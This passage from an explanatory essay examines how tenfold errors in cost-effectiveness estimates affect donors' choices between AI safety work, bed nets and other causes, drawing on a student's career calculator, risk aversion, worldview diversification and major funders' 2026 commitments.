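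The Center for AI Safety estimated that shift by asking practitioners what they believed and adjusting the answers for consistency; nobody measured it. It recommends that future studies compare participants' research records with those of a control group. It also finds that switching between two plausible views of which topics are relevant can change the results by more than three orders of magnitude. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing similar events than for comparing events to salaries.

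The figure of 29,000 also comes from scaling up a $5,200 event about 200 times. Taken literally, it means that $1 million spent on socials would produce nearly twice the career calculator's estimate of 15,000 researcher-years for the whole field. The two units differ, but socials could not plausibly produce that much, and the Center for AI Safety says that they scale less well than workshops and prizes.

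The model's largest omission is the link between research and risk. 29,000 research years would remove no risk if each one removed none. The model also leaves out interactions between programmes and the possibility that research has no effect until it passes some threshold.

### A wrong input in a career calculator

The student who built the career calculator wanted a deliberately sceptical estimate, to compare AI safety research with earning money to donate. It multiplies these inputs:

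- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% reduction in that risk for each doubling of research
- 1.7 researcher-years from the new graduate, added to the field's 15,000
- a 30% chance that nobody equally good would otherwise have done the work
- 90 billion people at stake, including future generations, after allowing for other causes of extinction and for a possible recovery

Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.016% of a doubling. The product is about 1,700 lives saved. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost about $9 million at the calculator's price of $5,400 per life. The student reports $13.6 million, apparently because the calculator uses the 7% reduction per doubling that the student gives in a comment. Matching the career through donations would take about $5.1 million a year.

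The student attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The calculator also cited the group's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive as being from January 2026, but the real forecast was from January 2023. The student, who had used the AI model Claude to find sources, could not remember where the 0.75% came from and added a correction to the post.

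Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the result by 33, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. The career is then worth about $450 million instead of $13.6 million, and a graduate would have to donate $170 million a year to match it. The correction strengthens the student's conclusion, since hardly any graduate could donate even $5 million a year.

The 5% reduction per doubling has less support than the 0.75% figure did. It comes from a forum commenter's suggestion of 5–10%, so there is no original forecast to check it against. If the true figure were 0.1%, the career would be worth about $6.5 million even with a 25% risk, which is less than the student first reported.

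### Work that makes AI more dangerous

All these figures are too high if some safety work raises the risk. Research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, which can attract investment and speed up development. Warnings about powerful AI may encourage people to build it. NunoSempere is unsure whether the AI safety community's overall effect has been positive, and notes that the rationality community, an online movement with close ties to AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

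Let p be the chance that a project helps, if it has any effect, and h the size of the harm relative to the benefit. The share of the estimated benefit that remains is:

p − (1 − p) × h

| Chance that the work helps | Harm 30% as large as the benefit | Harm as large as the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 70% | 61% | 40% |
| 55% | 42% | 10% |
| 50% | 35% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | −40% |

If the work is likely to help, allowing for possible harm changes the estimate by much less than a factor of ten. If help and harm are about equally likely and equally large, a small change in those probabilities can remove the whole advantage or reverse it.

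Part of the harm from projects that speed up AI is lost research time. Suppose that the field's total research grows by 21% a year and that a $10 million project adds 0.67% to a total of $1.5 billion. If the project also brought dangerous AI forward by about 13 days, the field would lose as much research as the project added. The 13-day figure doesn't depend on the level of risk or on tractability, because both affect the gain and the loss equally.

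Thirteen days is a small margin for work that companies can use in their products. NunoSempere suggests favouring research with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, which studies how AI systems work internally. AI is also now so prominent that further warnings may no longer attract much extra investment.

### How growth in the field lowers returns

A count from September 2025 found about 600 technical and 500 other full-time AI safety staff at 113 organisations. The number of technical staff was growing by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would have about 1,400 people by the end of 2026. At NunoSempere's figure of $70,000 to $150,000 each, they would cost $100 million to $210 million a year. This estimate leaves out computing costs, and probably some safety work inside AI companies, so total spending could be several times higher.

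If returns to research are logarithmic, the value of another researcher is inversely proportional to the total amount of research. Growth of 21% a year therefore lowers that value by 17% a year, which halves it in less than four years and cuts it to a tenth in twelve. The Center for AI Safety discounts later research at a similar rate, 20% a year, on the grounds that early researchers have more influence on the direction of a small field. Others think later research may be more useful, because researchers will have more advanced AI systems to study.

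A large new funder would lower returns much faster. If the field would otherwise spend $1.5 billion in total before dangerous AI arrives, an extra $1 billion a year for seven years would bring the total to $8.5 billion and cut the value of a further dollar by a factor of almost six.

The value of additional money and additional labour may not fall at the same rate. MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that applications are growing 1.8-fold a year but the number of people doing research is growing only 1.25-fold. If a lack of funded positions causes the gap, donations could still achieve a lot, but many applicants would take positions that someone else would have filled. If a shortage of experienced mentors causes it, extra money for salaries would achieve much less.

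## When a factor of ten should change a decision

Donors who learn that an estimate is ten times too high do not always need to change their decision. That depends on whether the error affects both options, how far apart the options originally were, and whether the donors are choosing one option or dividing a budget.

### Changes that affect both options

A factor that multiplies the value of both options cancels out. The table shows what happens to three comparisons in the baseline example, with 10^14 future lives, when one input falls to a tenth of its value. The last column assumes that both projects aim to prevent the same catastrophe.

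| Input that falls to a tenth | AI risk work and bed nets | AI risk work and pandemic work | Two AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of future lives | Tenfold change | No change | No change |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Tenfold change | Tenfold change | No change |
| Risk that one of the AI projects removes | Tenfold change | Tenfold change | Tenfold change |

The number of future lives cancels out when longtermists compare AI with pandemics, so they can argue about which should come first without agreeing on how many people will ever live. It also cancels out of the comparison with bed nets in models where saving a child makes the population permanently larger.

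A popular one-sided adjustment is the claim that AI will soon make work on other causes pointless. Its proponents argue that AI that does what people want might cure malaria and end factory farming by itself, while misaligned AI might kill everyone the work had helped. They also argue that the upheaval might make today's plans obsolete, so donors should save their money until it is over.

AI does not cut the value of bed nets by anywhere near a factor of ten. Nets last only about three years, and a child they save this year will still be alive if AI wipes out malaria in five. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, nets lose at most about 10% of their value. A tenfold loss would require a 90% chance. Projects that take twenty years to produce benefits could lose more, especially if they are held up by the lack of an invention that AI could supply. But many obstacles are political. Effective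 HIV drugs already exist, but they do not reach patients when governments stop paying for them, and companies that profit from factory farming will have AI too.

The same upheaval could make today's AI safety research and AI laws obsolete. If it destroys half of the value on each side, the ranking stays the same. Some work on other causes would gain value. Lack of knowledge is one of the main obstacles to making biological weapons, so if AI supplies that knowledge, controls on the ingredients matter more. Forecasts of total upheaval have also failed. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government.

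This argument only answers the claim that AI makes bed nets useless. It gives no reason to change an estimate that AI risk work is 5,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets.

### How far ahead the leading option is

If the estimate for one cause is wrong by a factor of ten, the error can reverse a ranking only if the two causes are less than a factor of ten apart. Suppose a donor's uncertainty about one cause's advantage over the other follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

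| Median advantage of AI risk work | Chance that nets are better | Chance after the median falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 50% |
| 100 | 16% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 7% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.6% |

If the median advantage is 10, a tenfold overestimate turns a moderately good bet into a coin toss, but if it is 10,000, the donor is still very probably right. With the baseline's 5,000 as the median, the error raises the chance that nets are better from 3% to 9%. If only present people count and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, the advantage is 4, and the error raises the chance that nets are better from 38% to 58%.

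These figures are the chances of picking the worse option. Someone who maximises expected value looks at the mean, which is far above the median when the uncertainty is this large. By that measure, AI risk work stays ahead even at a median of 1, because there is a small chance that it is millions of times better. The table is more useful to donors who distrust the top end of the distribution, or who want to know whether further research could change their minds.

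A large gap is also no protection against several errors in the same direction, which people who favour a cause may well make.

### One winner or a shared budget

If each extra dollar given to a cause does as much good as the one before, the best plan is to give everything to the cause with the highest estimated good per dollar. A tenfold change in an estimate then matters only if it changes which cause ranks first, in which case all the money should go to the new top cause.

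With diminishing returns, it makes sense to divide a large budget. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, and that a and b are the weights of two causes, meaning how much good it would do to increase the money each receives by the same percentage. If the causes receive x and y dollars, a further dollar is worth a ÷ x in one and b ÷ y in the other. The best division makes these equal:

x ÷ y = a ÷ b

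The money is therefore in the same proportion as the weights. The table compares this with constant returns and with returns that diminish faster.

| Ratio of weights | Leading cause's share, constant returns | Share if doubling a cause's money halves the value of the next dollar (logarithmic) | Share if doubling it cuts that value to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | Any split | 50% | 50% |
| 10:1 | 100% | 91% | 76% |
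| 100:1 | 100% | 99.0% | 91% |
| 1,000:1 | 100% | 99.9% | 97% |

With logarithmic returns, the first factor of ten moves 41% of the budget and the third moves less than 1%. The third still matters a great deal to the smaller cause, whose share of a $1 billion budget falls from $9.9 million to $1 million.

Most donors are too small to divide their money this way, because the formula applies to all the money a cause receives. Suppose that other people give $100 million to one cause and $50 million to another, and that a donor weights them 10:1. The first cause should then receive ten times as much as the second, or $500 million, so anyone with less than $400 million should give all of it to the first. If the correct weights turn out to be equal, the second cause is underfunded and a small donor should give everything to it instead. A tenfold correction can therefore move all of one person's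 money, while the first cause's ideal share of total funding falls from 91% to 50%.

### When more research is worth its cost

Research that cannot change a decision is worth nothing to the person making it, however much uncertainty it removes. Suppose that a donor with $100 million thinks AI risk work is equally likely to be 0.4 or 4 times as cost-effective as nets. The average is 2.2, so without further research the money goes to AI. If the donor could find out the truth first, half of the time the money would go to nets instead, and the average would rise to:

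0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

Finding out would be worth up to $12 million, or 12% of the budget, because the remaining $88 million at 2.5 does as much good as $100 million at 2.2. A study with only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question would be worth about $1.3 million.

If AI risk work is either 50 or 5,000 times as good as nets, the uncertainty is ten times larger, but resolving it cannot change the choice between the two. Research is most valuable when the work might do harm. If AI risk work is equally likely to be ten times as good as nets or to do five times as much harm as nets do good, it would be worth spending more than half of the budget to find out which. This favours studying whether a project might do harm over refining estimates of how many people will live in the Milky Way.

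The amount of money also matters. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, a guide to a fund that divides donations between causes, suggests that a 0.001% improvement in spending hundreds of millions of dollars could justify $1 million of modelling. The arithmetic is wrong, because 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000, and the improvement would have to be 0.5% to be worth $1 million. That is still a small improvement when options may differ by orders of magnitude, so the conclusion is reasonable at that scale. But the fund has so far distributed just over $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*. To justify $1 million of research on that sum alone, the money would have to do more than twice as much good. The research is worth its cost only if it guides much larger sums later.

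Little of this research exists. Rethink Priorities (2026) estimates that in 2025 only 2% of the effective altruism movement's work on setting priorities compared projects across causes. The rest compared causes in broad terms or projects within a single cause. Waiting for better estimates also has a drawback, particularly for AI risk work, whose value per dollar is likely to fall as the field grows.

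### Aversion to risk

The calculations so far maximise expected value. Many people would rather take a 99% chance of saving 10 lives than a 1% chance of saving 1,200, although the first saves 9.9 lives on average and the second saves 12. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three attitudes that could lead people away from maximising expected value, and applies each to two hypothetical existential risk projects. The riskier project has a higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect, and there is more doubt about whether that effect would be good.

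| What the donor especially wants to avoid | Riskier project | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| The worst states of the world, such as extinction | Stays well ahead of other causes if its effects last 10,000 years or more | Same |
| Achieving nothing or doing harm | Worse than doing nothing, even with slight aversion | Survives slight aversion but not moderate aversion |
| Acting on uncertain probabilities | Drops sharply, and with strong aversion becomes worse than doing nothing | Can remain a good choice |

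With no risk aversion, and effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years, the existential risk projects modelled by Rethink Priorities are between 5 and 100 times as cost-effective as the best alternatives, which help hens and shrimp. A modest aversion to making no difference cancels that lead. Someone who maximises expected value would choose a gamble that might save 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain if the gamble had more than a 1% chance of success. Rethink Priorities finds that someone who insists on at least a 3% chance should not fund any of the existential risk projects.

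A simple version of the theory shows how a threefold difference in attitude to risk can have such a large effect. Suppose a chance p of the best outcome counts as p^k, where k is above 1 for people who dislike risk. Someone who treats a 3% chance as if it were 1% has a k of about 1.31. In the baseline example, that person would count the 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion averts a catastrophe as about 1 in 3.7 million, and the advantage with 10^14 future lives would fall from 5,000 to about 140.

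AI risk work is still ahead at that point. But suppose the money also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. For someone who maximises expected value, this lowers the advantage only from 5,000 to 4,500. The risk-averse donor counts the chance of harm as 1.31 in a million, almost five times the shrunken chance of success, so the advantage becomes about −520. For such a donor, a tenfold change in the size of the future matters less than whether a project could backfire.

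Aversion to making no difference is hard to defend when many people face separate gambles. If 100,000 donors each choose between the 10 lives and the 1,200, the safe choices save about 990,000 people in total, and the gambles almost certainly save more, at around 1.2 million. AI risk is different because everyone's money affects the same event, so the gambles do not average out. Even so, wanting one's own donation to be decisive seems a poor reason to let a preventable catastrophe happen. Giving extra weight to harm that one might cause is easier to justify.

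Some moral theories do not add up benefits. Under contractualism, an act has to be justifiable to each person it affects. Rethink Priorities argues that this view favours the most reliable health programmes over existential risk work, even if the latter has a higher expected value. A child who will probably die without a bed net has a strong claim to help, whereas each person has only a weak claim to a tiny reduction in their own risk.

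Campaigns for cage-free hens do well under almost every attitude to risk that Rethink Priorities tested. Using Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, the campaigns do more than ten times as much good as nets at nearly any level of risk aversion. The exception is a very strong aversion to causing harm, under which the chance that the campaigns backfire makes them worse than doing nothing. A donor unsure which attitude is right may prefer an option that does good under most of them, although this would mean giving up a much larger expected benefit if existential risk work has very long-lasting effects.

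### Cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky's distinction between sequence thinking and cluster thinking leads to a similar preference. In sequence thinking, as in the baseline example, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever the combined guesses imply. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against each other, giving limited weight to any perspective that rests on weak evidence, however large the numbers it produces.

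Suppose a donor gives an expected value calculation a quarter of the weight in a decision, and divides the rest among the track record of similar projects, the opinions of informed people and the chance of learning from the results. That weight is the same whether one option's expected value is 500 or 5,000 times the other's. A tenfold correction therefore matters only if it changes which option has the higher expected value, or if finding the error makes the donor trust the calculation less.

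The method protects against a single bad input, which can ruin a long multiplication. It is also vague, because nobody has a rule for deciding what counts as a separate perspective, and a donor can skew the result by splitting one into two. It could also lead people to undervalue a cause that really is thousands of times better. Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for reaching decisions. That division seems sensible when the calculation depends on guesses about the far future.

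### Dividing a budget between worldviews

Worldview diversification applies the same caution to a budget. A funder splits its money among several worldviews, then looks for the best projects within each share. One worldview might count only people alive in the near future, another might include animals, and a third might give full weight to future generations. In a newsletter for Coefficient Giving, Klemin lists worldview diversification among the "concepts essential to our grantmaking".

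If a funder divides a budget among outlooks by credence, a tenfold higher estimate for AI risk work doesn't change the allocation within an outlook that already gives AI its whole share. The size of each share matters much more, and depends on how plausible the funder finds each outlook. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that rankings of causes rely heavily on weakly supported philosophical conclusions, and takes this as a reason to diversify.

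*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* shows that people who dislike risk or uncertain probabilities can also have good reason to split their donations between organisations. If two projects each have an independent 50% chance of success, splitting the money between them instead of funding only one lowers the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%.

The fund that Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026 shows how this works with real money. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* sets out the steps:

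1. Researchers estimate the range of good that each recipient fund might do per dollar, and how quickly its returns diminish.
2. They define worldviews, which differ on how much animals matter, how to treat risk and how far ahead effects count. Each gets a credence.
3. Each worldview scores every fund.
4. Six methods of combining the worldviews, such as bargaining between them, each divide an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. The final division is a weighted average of the six.

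Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than a century away, so no estimate of the far future can affect their scores.

The model also reduces the value of work outside AI by 40% to allow for possible disruption by AI. This figure is a judgement based on informal conversations. When a commenter objected that 46% of the money went to animal welfare despite rapid progress in AI, Rethink Priorities staff replied that raising the reduction to 90% would not move much more money to AI. That change would multiply the value of AI work relative to other work by six, but it has little effect because projects with a low chance of success are still ruled out under cautious worldviews, and because returns diminish as AI funds receive more money.

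Rethink Priorities considers the moral weight of animals, attitudes to risk and cluelessness at least as important as cost-effectiveness. Small changes in the share of total extinction risk assigned to AI, pandemics or nuclear war can also shift a significant part of the budget. Diversification therefore makes a donor rely less on one enormous number and more on credences that nobody can measure. The organisation tells readers not to treat its division of the budget as correct to the nearest percentage point.

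### How a large funder spends its money in 2026

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, the most in its history. For 2026 it first set aside $175 million for programmes that GiveWell recommends, then raised this to $1 billion in July. It has committed a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria, which brings the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). GiveWell committed $418 million from all its donors in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell, 2026, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*).

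The same funder also pays for AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. Some money goes to work that spans both causes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a programme of $10 million to $30 million to help people in poorer countries benefit from AI and avoid its risks.

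These individual commitments don't show how the whole budget is divided, but they are hard to reconcile with a single calculation in which AI risk work is 5,000 times as good as nets. With logarithmic returns and weights of 5,000:1, nets would get 0.02% of the money. Worldview diversification would explain the difference, as would a shortage of AI projects that could use billions of dollars well.

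Timing is also part of the explanation. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, describes the rise in global health giving as a temporary surge. Coefficient Giving expects billions of dollars from new donors in the coming years. It wants to fund good projects before that money arrives and build organisations that can spend it well.

Much of that money depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to AI safety funding if their shares fell by 80%, since several of the main donors have much of their wealth in AI. Some funding for bed nets also depends on AI. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), some future gains from those investments will pay for nets. A crash would therefore shrink both budgets, and would change the ranking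 only if it also changed how much good a dollar does in each cause.

Donors also have to consider what other funders will do. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the chief executive says the organisation's interests overlap with those of the OpenAI Foundation, which has made resilience to AI one of its main areas. With diminishing returns, more spending on AI resilience by either funder lowers the value of the next dollar the other spends on it.

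### Choices within AI work

When two kinds of AI work are compared, the size of the future and most of the ethical assumptions affect both, so the gap between them is much smaller than the gap between AI work and bed nets. A factor of ten can then easily decide which ranks higher.

Hutchinson describes such a case in her account of why longtermists have moved from extinction towards extreme concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to gain lasting control. She gives several reasons for the change:

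- AI systems understand what people want better than many researchers expected ten years ago, which makes misaligned AI seem somewhat less likely. More people also work on the problem, so each addition may achieve less.
- AI has progressed steadily and fairly fast. This gives some people time to plan how to seize control of it, but may not give governments time to respond.
- The US federal government has opposed safety laws and shown less respect for the separation of powers than she would have expected.

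Hutchinson also suspects that part of the change has little to do with evidence. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the danger of ambitious people vivid, and concentration of power is easier to explain to the public than extinction. One commenter suggested another reason, that humanity could survive and still miss most of what a good future could offer. Hutchinson replied that this argument already existed in the late 2010s, so it cannot easily explain a recent change. She now gives somewhat more priority to dangers other than extinction, but is unsure how much more to give them.

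In his reply, MacAskill doubts that AI would prevent life from spreading to the stars, and the rest of his argument concerns neglectedness. He estimates that people in effective altruism and AI safety put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally important and tractable, an extra dollar spent on preventing concentration of power would do 10 to 100 times as much good as one spent on AI safety.

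Suppose instead that AI safety has 30 times the weight. If the resource ratio is 10, the next dollar does three times as much good in AI safety. If the ratio is 100, it does about three times as much good on concentration of power. MacAskill's range is one order of magnitude wide, and the choice depends on where in that range the true ratio falls.

The gap would also close quickly if people acted on it. If AI safety has 100 times the resources of another cause, moving a tenth of them to that cause would change the ratio to 90 to 11. The other cause's advantage from neglectedness would fall from a factor of 100 to about 8, so the argument for switching may hold only for the first few people who switch.

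MacAskill also surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026, asking where they would send a very capable person who could work productively on any of nine problems. Concentration of power came first and misaligned AI second. AI's effects on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after the arrival of human-level AI, and biological risks came fifth. He warns that the sample is tiny and probably unrepresentative. Because the question is about where one more person would help most, a high rank may reflect neglect rather than the size of the problem. The question also leaves out how well a real person's skills fit each job.

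Some work helps with both dangers without requiring a choice between them. Hutchinson notes that slowing AI development would give the world more time to prepare for both, and that protecting whistleblowers in AI companies would help people find out about either.
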